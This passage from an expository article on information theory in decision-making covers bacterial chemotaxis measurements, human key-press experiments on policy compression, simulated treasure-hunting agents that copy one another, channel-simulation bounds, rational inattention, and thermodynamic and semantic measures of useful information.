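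Suppose the cell spends a fraction w of its time running, and a fraction f of its loss of direction comes from tumbles, with the rest coming from the random jostling of water molecules. For small ε,

drift speed / swimming speed = w f ε / 3,

information rate = w k ε² / 6 nats per second.

Both formulas use the fact that x² averages 1/3 over all directions in three dimensions. The drift is proportional to ε, but the information is proportional to ε², just as in the ten-box task near the baseline. Eliminating ε gives the limit:

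drift speed / swimming speed ≤ f √(2w × information rate / 3k).

A cell therefore needs four times as much information to climb a concentration gradient twice as fast. With only 0.01 bits per second, a typical cell can drift up the gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed. It would need about 1 bit per second to find out before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling.

*Bounding Information flow in E. Coli chemotaxis*, the summary of a conference talk, gives a simpler but looser limit. According to this summary, climbing a gradient at an average speed V requires an information rate of at least V²/2D, where D measures how quickly cells spread out at random when there is no gradient. Researchers can calculate this minimum from films of swimming bacteria, without measuring anything inside the cells.

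### Measuring the cells

To find the actual information rate, Mattingly and colleagues measured the activity of CheA, an enzyme that relays signals from the cell's receptors. They fixed cells to a surface so that movement couldn't affect the signal, then raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10% and recorded how 442 cells responded. They also measured the enzyme's random fluctuations in 262 cells at a constant concentration. Recordings of free-swimming cells showed which signals a cell normally encounters. From these three sets of data, they calculated the rate at which the enzyme's activity gains information about the gradient.

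They also filmed cells in four gradients to measure the drift. The table is derived from their fitted values for three of the gradients. The steepness is roughly the fractional rise in concentration over a millimetre.

| Steepness, per mm | Information acquired, bits per second | Drift, % of swimming speed | Fastest drift with that information, % | Least information for the actual drift, bits per second |
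|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0022 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0088 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.0038 |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 0.015 |

The cells climbed at 66% of the maximum speed, give or take 5 percentage points. Because speed grows with the square root of information, a cell that used its information perfectly could have climbed as fast with 44% (0.66²) of the information the enzyme picked up. The other 56% includes both information that never reaches the motors and information that the motors use badly, and the experiment can't separate the two.

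The limit also applies only to the cell's usual pattern of runs and tumbles. In water, where the experiment was done, a cell that tumbled less often could climb faster with the same information. Measured against the best possible pattern, real cells reach about 35% of the maximum speed, and the minimum information needed for their speed drops to about 12% of what they acquire. Frequent tumbling may still be better in other environments, such as gels, where cells have to turn often to escape from dead ends.

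### Why the cells don't have more information

In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that physics limits how much information bacteria can get, even if more would let them climb faster. Molecules reach a cell's receptors at random, so even a perfect counter can't measure the concentration exactly. Bacteria seemed to be close to this limit.

*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the information in the enzyme's activity with the information available to an ideal cell that registers every molecule as it arrives. The comparison included only information about how fast the concentration is changing now, because a cell can't use a record of past changes to climb. In shallow gradients, real cells had at most about 1.4% of the information available to the ideal cell. In the steepest gradient they had about 10%,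 mainly because the ideal cell had little left to gain. Even cells at the 95th percentile were only about five times closer to the limit. *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (Kamino, 2026) attributes the gap to noise in the cell's own signal processing.

This figure is consistent with the 66% because cells act fairly efficiently on the information they have, but have very little of it. By the square-root rule, cells with a hundred times more information would climb about ten times faster, and cells with ten times more would climb about three times faster. In simulations, ideal cells did climb much faster than cells with realistic noise.

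A bacterium can climb a gradient even if it often misjudges whether the concentration has changed. It only needs to be right slightly more often than it is wrong, because small gains add up over many runs. Berg and Purcell had assumed that a cell must be able to detect the change within a single run, but Mattingly and colleagues simulated cells whose signal was more than 30 times weaker than Berg and Purcell's threshold, and the cells still climbed the gradient.

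A similar assumption may explain why earlier researchers put the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Their model had the cell start a new measurement every 0.1 second, but its direction persists for about 0.45 second, so an ideal cell could average over a longer time. The information available grows with the cube of the averaging time, so the correction puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit than they estimated.

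Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, finds the study compelling but doubts that the cells need more information. Earlier work had suggested that bacteria follow a cautious strategy that maximizes food uptake under the least favorable pattern of concentrations. Noise can also produce occasional very long runs, which help cells explore when food is patchy. If worst-case uptake or exploration matters more to a bacterium than speed in a steady gradient, drift is the wrong measure of performance and the minimum would be different. Endres also points out that the study relies mainly on information-theoretic formulas, and calls for simulations with more biochemical detail.

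Mattingly and colleagues suggest further reasons why cells fall short of the physical limit. The sensors have to work across a wide range of concentrations and detect several kinds of food, which weakens their response to any one of them. Laboratory strains have also spent many generations migrating in groups, which creates steep gradients where even a poor sensor is good enough. Measuring many individual cells could help decide between these explanations. If even one cell came close to the limit, the shortfall in the others couldn't be due to a constraint that applies to every cell.

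### People pressing keys

With people, both the situation and the action are easy to record. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Participants saw one picture at a time, usually had two seconds to respond, and were then told whether they had earned a point. Psychologists call the mutual information between picture and key "policy complexity". They call a strategy "compressed" if it uses less information by depending less on the picture.

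One prediction of the exponential solution can be tested without knowing a person's β. If two keys are equally good or equally bad for a picture, someone on the information-payoff curve should press each in proportion to how often they press it overall. Standard learning models instead predict that people will press the two keys equally often.

In the first task, one picture appeared 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, so people pressed the key for the common picture most. When they made mistakes on a rare picture, they should have pressed this key at least three times as often as the other wrong one. They pressed it only slightly more often. When all three pictures were equally common, they had no such preference.

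People also earned more when one picture was common, without using more information. The curve predicts this, because always pressing the best key then takes 1.37 bits instead of 1.58, and a person who ignores the pictures can still press the best key 60% of the time.

The second task gives a clearer idea of how far people are from the minimum. In one version, each picture had its own correct key, so a perfect score required at least 1.58 bits. In the other, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. Pressing the shared key every time gave a perfect score, so the minimum for this version was zero bits.

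People preferred the shared key to the equally good alternatives, and their mutual information was lower than in the first version, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The minimum for a perfect score had fallen to zero, and people still responded differently to different pictures, so all of the information in their key presses was excess. A small part of it may be a statistical artefact, since even someone who pressed keys at random would appear to have about 0.03 bit after 90 presses. People also have to try several keys before finding out that one works for every picture, and those who have already found a correct key for each picture gain no points by switching to the shared one.

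Time pressure had a larger effect. In the third task, two of the three pictures shared a correct key. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, people's mutual information and scores both fell by about half a standard deviation. Most of the change came from the third picture, where people pressed the shared key by mistake more often. They didn't make the corresponding mistake more often on the other two pictures. So people in a hurry chose their most common action more often, as an agent on the curve does when β decreases.

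People's response times also partly fit the theory. Lai and Gershman modelled them with ln[p(a|s)/p(a)], the same quantity that Wu and Sims penalize in their simulated learners. It is large when a person reserves a key for a particular picture. But people kept getting faster as they learned, even in conditions where their actions came to carry more information, so the model also needed a term for how uncertain a person still was about which key to press.

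These experiments support the general form of the best strategy, but a person can lean towards common actions and still be some way from the curve. Several versions of the compression model fitted the data about equally well, so Lai and Gershman chose between them by how well each reproduced the course of learning.

*The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* compares people with the curve directly. Both patients and healthy volunteers earned less than the best possible reward for the information they used. The patients used less information on average and fell further below the curve. The more recent *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the framework to tasks with many possible actions. Someone who considers only some of the actions may miss the best strategy, even if they use information well when choosing among those.

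### Digested information

Simulated agents can also get information from one another. An agent that pursues a goal has to act on what it knows about the goal, so its actions reveal some of that knowledge to anyone watching. Salge and Polani call this digested information. The agent has already picked out what matters from its surroundings, and other agents with the same goal can use the result, even if the first agent doesn't intend to communicate. Biologists have found, for example, that bees forage better where experienced bees are already at work.

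Salge and Polani simulated agents searching a 25-by-25 grid whose opposite edges join up, with food in one cell. Each agent could see only nearby cells and moved in whichever direction it expected to learn the most from. One move by an agent carried about 0.1 bit of information about the food's location, while looking at a single cell gave about 0.01 bit. An agent on its own took about 76 turns to find the food.

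When ten agents could see one another's last moves, the average search fell to about 65 turns, and with 95 agents it fell to 49. An agent searching alone can't average fewer than 57.6 turns, because it sees 25 of the 625 cells at the start and at most five new ones per turn, so it needs at least 120 turns to see the rest. In the group of 95, the other agents must therefore have provided information that an agent couldn't have gathered in time by itself.

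With more than about 100 agents, searches became slower again. Salge and Polani suspected that agents were sometimes misled by one another's mistakes, which then spread.

### Treasure hunters who copy one another

Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear*, studied this problem with ten agents and the ten possible treasure locations from the ten-box task. Watching another agent is less useful there than in the grid, because seeing a lone searcher make one visit reveals less than a tenth as much about the treasure as inspecting a location. But watching uses no turns, and an agent can watch all nine others.

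In the main simulations, the treasure had a 1% chance of moving each turn. An agent that allowed for this found it in 18% of its visits, compared with about 15% for one that assumed the treasure would stay put. The agents saw some of one another's visits, but not whether those visits succeeded.

| Agents | Hit rate | I(S;A), bits | RI at that hit rate, bits | Excess, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.18 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
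| One watches nine that don't watch (treasure fixed) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| All see 30% of visits | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| All see more than 60% of visits | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing more visits helped the agents until they saw about 30% of them. At 50% and above, the agents did no better than chance. They all went to the same location and found treasure only when it happened to move there.

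Two reasonable habits caused the collapse. Because the treasure can move, an agent never rules out a location it has found empty. Each agent also treats every visit it sees as independent evidence, even when the other agents are copying one another. If enough of them go to the same place, their apparent agreement outweighs what the agent has just seen for itself. People can make the same mistake. A diner who has heard good things about an empty restaurant may join the crowd next door, even though most of that crowd may have followed others too.

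An agent couldn't do better by changing only its own habits. When the other nine agents saw 30% of visits, the tenth also did best at around 30%. If it saw fewer, it missed useful information, and if it saw more, it followed the others' mistakes.

Salge and Polani interpret the 0.19 bit of excess as a sign that agents were passing on false beliefs. That may be right, but the figure needs some care because the simulation treats all ten locations alike. The renumbering argument behind the ten-box formula implies that the agents should lie exactly on the curve once we pool their visits over many runs. Something must therefore have made the locations unequal, most likely chance events within individual runs. The treasure moves only about ten times in 1,000 turns. If the group spends 100 turns at location 4 while the treasure is at location 7, that run contains a strong correlation between the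 two, but the correlation would disappear in an average over enough runs.

The same argument explains why the lone hunters are on the curve. They spread their misses evenly over the wrong locations without trying to be economical. The agents that see more than 60% of visits are also on the curve, at its zero point, although they perform worst.

### Comparing the distances

The studies differ in where they measure information, which makes their results hard to compare.

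| System | Where the information was measured | Minimum as a share of that information |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a gradient | An enzyme between receptors and motors | 44% |
| People with one key that always works | Key presses | 0% |
| Lone treasure hunter | Visits | 100% |
| Hunters that see 30% of visits | Visits | 58% |

The lone hunter looks better than the bacterium largely because its information was measured at the last possible stage. We can instead measure what it remembers. A hunter that has just started has no information about where the treasure is, and one that has ruled out five locations has 1 bit. Averaged over all turns, its memory holds 0.64 bit. The hunter finds the treasure in 18% of visits, which requires only 7% of that information. The best strategy with 0.64 bit would find it in 47% of visits, but the hunter can't use that strategy because it learns only which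 locations are empty.

Agents with the same share can also lose very different amounts of payoff. The bacteria could climb about one and a half times as fast with the information they acquire. The hunters that see 30% of visits could raise their hit rate from 32% to 40% with the information in their actions. The people in the shared-key task could not have gained by using their information better, because someone who ignored the pictures could already earn every point.

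## What costs does the minimum leave out?

The lone treasure hunter's visits carry 0.042 bit about the treasure's location, which is the minimum for its hit rate of 18%. But it must take in more than that per visit to hunt this well. Inspecting the first location gives it 0.47 bit. By the time it finds the treasure, it has taken in all 3.32 bits, an average of 0.60 bit for each of its 5.5 visits. Relevant information is a lower limit on what an agent's actions must carry, and the agent may have to take in much more.

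### Taking information in

Suppose an agent chooses its action using only a sensor reading, O. Someone who already has the reading learns nothing more about the state from the action, so the reading and the action together reveal I(S;O). We can also get this total by starting with what the action reveals and adding whatever the reading adds to it:

I(S;O) = I(S;A) + I(S;O|A).

The last term is never negative, so the sensor must take in at least as much information about the state as the actions carry, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

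The two amounts can be equal. In the ten-box task, a faulty sensor might indicate the right box half the time and each of the wrong boxes equally often the rest of the time. An agent that always picks the indicated box finds the treasure half the time, and the readings and the actions both carry 0.74 bit, which is RI(0.5). An agent with a perfect sensor would have to add the same errors itself to keep its actions at 0.74 bit, and its sensor would still take in 3.32 bits.

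Few sensors make exactly the errors that would achieve the minimum, and some relevant information can't be obtained without taking in other information too. Suppose an agent must open the left door if two coins on a table show the same face, and the right door if they differ. The task requires 1 bit. Seeing one coin doesn't help, so an agent that looks at the coins must take in 2 bits to get the one it needs. Van Dijk calls the extra information that comes along with the relevant part "concomitant information".

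Van Dijk measured how much more information a sensor takes in than the agent's actions use, in a seven-by-seven grid whose opposite edges join up. Each task was to reach a particular cell, with a penalty of 1 per step and 5 for entering any of three dangerous cells. For each task, van Dijk found the optimal strategy that needs the least information, then the sensor that supports this strategy while taking in as little as possible about the agent's position. These sensors took in two to three times as much information as the actions used. A sensor that randomised for the agent, like the faulty one in the ten-box task, could have closed the gap, but van Dijk's sensors were deterministic.

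The surplus can be useful later. In van Dijk's simulations, a sensor adapted to one goal often let the agent reach other goals almost as efficiently. When van Dijk replaced the sensor reading with the action the agent would have taken for its first goal, the agent did much worse on many of the others. In another simulation, the agent added goals one at a time and its sensor adapted to each. After 7 of the 46 possible goals, the sensor already allowed nearly optimal performance on all 46. Van Dijk suggests that a similar process could explain how a parasitic fly came to find its bush-cricket hosts by ear. The fly's hearing organ evolved from one that related flies use to sense head movements.

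There are two ways to account for sensing. If the agent's sensor is fixed, we can search only the strategies that it allows. For an agent whose instrument reports only which half of the boxes is correct, the minimum for a 20% hit rate is 1 bit instead of 0.064. If the sensor can also change, we can penalize the information used in both sensing and choosing an action. *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners* (Marzen, 2024) puts one penalty on the information that an agent's sensory state keeps about its past observations and actions, and another on the information that passes from this state to its next action. The information-payoff curve then becomes a surface showing the highest reward for each combination of the two amounts.

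### One decision at a time

An agent can reach RI(0.5) in the ten-box task only by randomising. If it always does the same thing in the same state, H(A|S) is zero, so its actions carry H(A) bits of information about the state. To find the treasure half the time, such an agent must succeed for five of the ten possible locations. It needs the least information if it opens box 2, 3, 4 or 5 when the treasure is there, and box 1 otherwise. It then opens box 1 in 60% of hunts and each of the other four in 10%, so its actions carry 1.77 bits, compared with the minimum of 0.74.

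The difference matters if one part of the agent senses the treasure and has to signal to another part which box to open. Marzen points out that when an agent codes its actions one at a time, the average code length depends on H(A), not I(S;A). For the deterministic strategy, the best code uses one binary digit for box 1 and three for each of the other four boxes, an average of 1.8 digits per hunt.

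An informant who describes 1,000 hunts in a single message can get close to 0.74 bit per hunt, but an animal usually has to act on the first situation before it sees the next 999.

A single decision takes fewer extra bits if the two parts share some randomness, such as a list drawn up beforehand. Suppose the list marks five-ninths of hunts, chosen at random, as guesses and names a random box for each. In those hunts, the sensing part sends nothing and the acting part opens the box on the list. In the other four-ninths, the sensing part sends the treasure's location. The agent finds the treasure in 4/9 + 5/9 × 1/10 = 1/2 of hunts and spreads its misses evenly, so it follows the best strategy and its actions carry 0.74 bit. But the messages average 4/9 × 3.32 = 1.48 bits per hunt.

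No scheme can reproduce this strategy one hunt at a time with less. Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, prove a lower limit that they call functional information. For each action, we compare its probability in each state with its overall probability. Let w(x) be the probability of a state in which the action is at least x times as likely as it is overall. The area under w is always 1, so w has an entropy like any other probability distribution, and functional information is the average of this entropy over the actions:

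functional information = Σ p(a) × [−∫ w(x) log₂ w(x) dx].

In the best strategy for a 50% hit rate, the agent is 5 times as likely as usual (0.5/0.1) to open a box that holds the treasure, and 0.56 times as likely to open one that doesn't. So w is 1 up to 0.56 and 0.1 from 0.56 to 5. The first stretch contributes nothing because log₂ 1 is zero. The second contributes (5 − 0.56) × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.48 bits, exactly what the shared list achieves.

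| How the agent gets its information | Bits per hunt for a 50% hit rate |
|---|---|
| One message about many hunts | 0.74 |
| One hunt at a time, with a shared random list | 1.48 |
| One hunt at a time, with no shared randomness | 1.77 |

For other strategies, Flamich and colleagues show that a scheme with shared randomness can always come within 1.45 bits of the functional information. Other limits depend only on the mutual information. Li and El Gamal (2017) proved in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* that an average of I + log₂(I + 1) + 5 binary digits is always enough to reproduce a strategy whose actions carry I bits. Li (2026) lowered this limit to I + log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, though using whole digits can add up to one more.

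If the actions carry 100 bits, Li's limit is about 108 bits, so handling decisions separately adds at most 8%. The limit is less helpful when the actions carry little information. For the 0.74-bit strategy, it is 3.2 bits, more than twice what the shared list needs. The logarithmic term can't be dropped from the limit, because some strategies require it.

Li and El Gamal showed that, without shared randomness, RI(u) + log₂(RI(u) + 1) + 6 digits are enough to earn a payoff of u. Flamich and colleagues put the number needed within 2.45 bits of the lowest functional information of any strategy that earns the required payoff. For decisions that involve only a bit or two, as in many of the experiments on cells and people, these additions can exceed the minimum.

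Randomness can also matter over many decisions. To earn a given average payoff, the informant and the agent can agree on fixed lists and need no further randomness. But an agent facing an opponent may need its errors to be unpredictable, and then it has to reproduce the randomised strategy itself. Cuff (2012), in *Distributed Channel Synthesis*, worked out how much communication and shared randomness this requires. Suppose an informant sees a fair coin in every round. In half the rounds, chosen at random, the agent must press the key that matches the coin, and in the rest it must press a third key. Its actions carry 0.5 bit per round about the coin. If the two share a random list of the rounds that require the third key, the informant needs to send the coin's result only in the other rounds, which averages 0.5 bit per round. If they share no randomness, the informant must send 1 bit per round,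 even if they encode many rounds together.

### Is mutual information the right charge?

Even if an agent could reach the minimum, mutual information might not be what it pays for. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, people have limited attention and choose how to use it. They maximise

average payoff − λ I(S;A),

where λ is the price of information. With λ equal to 1/β, this is the problem that gives the information-payoff curve, and it has the same exponential solution.

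In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay connected this solution to the logit model, which economists use to predict choices such as how people get to work. The model gives each option a weight that rises exponentially with its payoff. Suppose commuters have no reason to prefer the bus or the train, so half take each. If the bus company paints half its buses red, the logit model has three equally weighted options and predicts that only a third of commuters will take the train. The rational inattention formula also multiplies each weight by p(a), the option's overall share, so the two colours of bus split the old bus share and the train keeps its half.

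The same formula makes a less plausible prediction about perception. Suppose someone briefly sees 100 red and blue dots and earns a point for naming the more common colour. People find this much easier when 99 dots are red than when 51 are. The formula predicts equal accuracy in both cases, because it depends on the state only through the payoffs, which are the same, and mutual information does not depend on how alike two states look.

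We could avoid this problem by making it more costly to tell similar states apart. We could also keep mutual information as the cost but model the eye as a noisy sensor that often confuses 51 red dots with 49. The sensor would then limit which strategies the person could use, and no amount of processing could raise accuracy in the close cases beyond what the sensor allows.

Lai and Gershman's experiments with pictures and keys also count against an exact cost of this kind, because people's mistakes favoured their most common key much less than the formula predicts. The experiments don't show which cost would fit better, because people were still learning which keys were correct.

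Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Rational Inattention*, argue that the penalty on mutual information follows from coherent prediction and need not be assumed. In their setup, the agent reports a probability for each state and then receives a score. Honest reporting must be the agent's best policy, and the score may depend only on the probability the agent gave to the state that occurred. The score must also treat predictions consistently when someone splits or merges states. Only a logarithmic score meets these conditions.

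The mutual information is the average improvement in this score from the prior probabilities to the updated ones. If the agent uses the best 50% strategy for the ten-box task, someone who knows its choice gives that box a probability of 0.5, up from 0.1. If the treasure is in that box, the score rises by log₂ 5 = 2.32. If it isn't, the probability given to its true location has fallen from 0.1 to 0.056, and the score drops by 0.85. The average gain is 0.74, the same as the mutual information in bits.

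This is a good reason to measure predictive improvement in bits, but it makes mutual information a benefit. Polson and Zantedeschi's introduction therefore adds it to the payoff, then treats the result as identical to the standard objective, which subtracts it. But if all actions had the same payoff, an agent maximizing the sum would learn as much as it could, while one maximizing the difference would learn nothing. Their formal definition does subtract mutual information, but the scoring argument doesn't justify penalizing an agent for better predictions.

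### Computation, memory and energy

Relevant information also doesn't count the computation needed to turn a sensor reading into an action. Suppose a chess player who can see the whole board has to say whether White can force a win. The answer is at most one bit, but working it out may take an enormous search. Whether White's queen is still on the board is also at most one bit, and the player can see that at a glance. We could deduct thinking time from the payoff, but we would need to know how long the computation takes, and we can't get that from mutual information.

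The minimum doesn't include storage either. If a bird hides food in one of eight equally likely places and returns for it months later, it needs 3 bits to choose the right place. The minimum would be the same if the bird had to remember the place for only a minute.

Physics does put a price on some of these operations. According to Landauer's principle, resetting one bit takes work of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, extended this reasoning to any rule that turns sensor readings into actions. If all the readings and actions have the same energy, the least work needed to turn one into the other is

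kT ln 2 × [H(O) − H(A)].

This ranks strategies very differently than mutual information does. Suppose the agent in the ten-box task has a perfect sensor, so H(O) is 3.32 bits. If it always opens the treasure's box, its actions carry 3.32 bits about the treasure, H(A) is also 3.32 bits, and the minimum work is zero. If it always opens box 1, its actions carry no information about the treasure and H(A) is zero, but it must do at least 3.32 × kT ln 2 of work to get rid of the reading.

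The second agent could avoid this by not having a sensor. The formula covers only the step from sensor reading to action, but getting the reading also takes energy. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* puts the minimum at kT ln 2 per bit of mutual information, so the agent that opens the treasure's box must use energy at that stage.

In Wolpert's account, random behaviour saves energy because it raises H(A). If the actions are more varied than the readings, the organism can gain usable energy from the heat around it. Wolpert therefore expects natural selection to favour organisms that behave as randomly as possible, except where a mistake would reduce their fitness. The strategy that best balances fitness against energy is approximately an exponential function of the two, much like the strategies on the information-payoff curve. But a process that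 wastes no energy in one environment will waste some in another, because its efficiency depends on how often each reading occurs.

These physical minimums are tiny compared with the energy that information can help a system gain. In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and a hungry system has time to visit only one. Learning which place takes one bit and raises the system's average gain by 500,000 joules, about 10²⁶ times the least work needed to acquire that bit. Real sensors and brains use far more energy than the physical minimum. A resting fly spends a tenth of its energy on its eyes, and that figure is a better guide to how much energy an animal uses to get information.

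### The information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test gives a rival definition of useful information that doesn't require a task. They define a system's semantic information as the least information it can keep without any change in its viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble a system's knowledge to different degrees by merging some states of its surroundings into groups, so that what the system knows depends only on the group. They then compare its viability after a set time across the different groupings.

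In one example, five places lie in a row and food is equally likely to be in any of them. An agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. It can eat food in its own place or the one next to it, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Merging those three leaves outcomes with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to this agent.

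The relevant information for the same problem can be much lower. Suppose the agent has time for only one move, and gets a payoff of 1 if it eats and 0 if it doesn't. It must go left if the food is at the far left and go right if the food is at the far right. In the other three cases, it can toss a coin. H(A) is then 1 bit and H(A|S) is 0.6 bit, so RI(1) is 0.4 bit. With time for three moves, the agent could go left once and then right twice wherever the food was, and RI(1) would be zero.

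| | Semantic information | Relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Viability after a set time | Average payoff |
| Required level | The system's actual viability | At least u |
| What can change | How finely the system distinguishes states | The whole strategy |
| Where information is measured | Between the system and its surroundings | Between state and action |
| Five places, one move | 1.37 bits | 0.4 bit |

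Most of the difference in this example arises because relevant information allows a different agent, one that goes left or right at random whenever either will do. If we instead merged the far left with the middle places, the agent would sometimes aim for the wrong side and miss the food.

The required level also matters when information does harm. The mutant bacterium that swims away from food would be more viable if its information about the food were scrambled. The test for semantic information requires viability to stay the same, so it counts these harmful bits as semantic information. Relevant information requires only a payoff of at least u, so the same bits would be excess under that measure.

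A system may also have more than one sufficient set of bits. If an animal knows of two equally good food stores and has time to reach only one, it can forget either store without harm, but not both. The amount of semantic information is still well defined, even though no single set of bits is the meaningful one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to payoffs because an outside observer has to choose them, but they acknowledge that a scientist also chooses the measure of viability. They defend their choice because viability applies to any physical system, and because an agent nearly always must keep existing to achieve anything else. They mainly measure viability as the negative of the system's entropy, since a living thing can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that the system is still the same kind of thing, since, as they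 note, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

This measure does put benefit and cost in the same unit. In the five-place model, scrambling everything the agent knows lowers its viability by 22.1 bits. The agent started with 2.32 bits of information, so the benefit of each bit is about 9.5 times the minimum cost of acquiring it.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe attempts to apply semantic information to other systems. Researchers have found that networks of coupled oscillators have thresholds like the one in the resource-gathering simulation, as does Daisyworld, a model planet whose living things help regulate its conditions. Bartlett and colleagues also discuss proposals to test the idea with synthetic cells built to respond to particular chemical signals.
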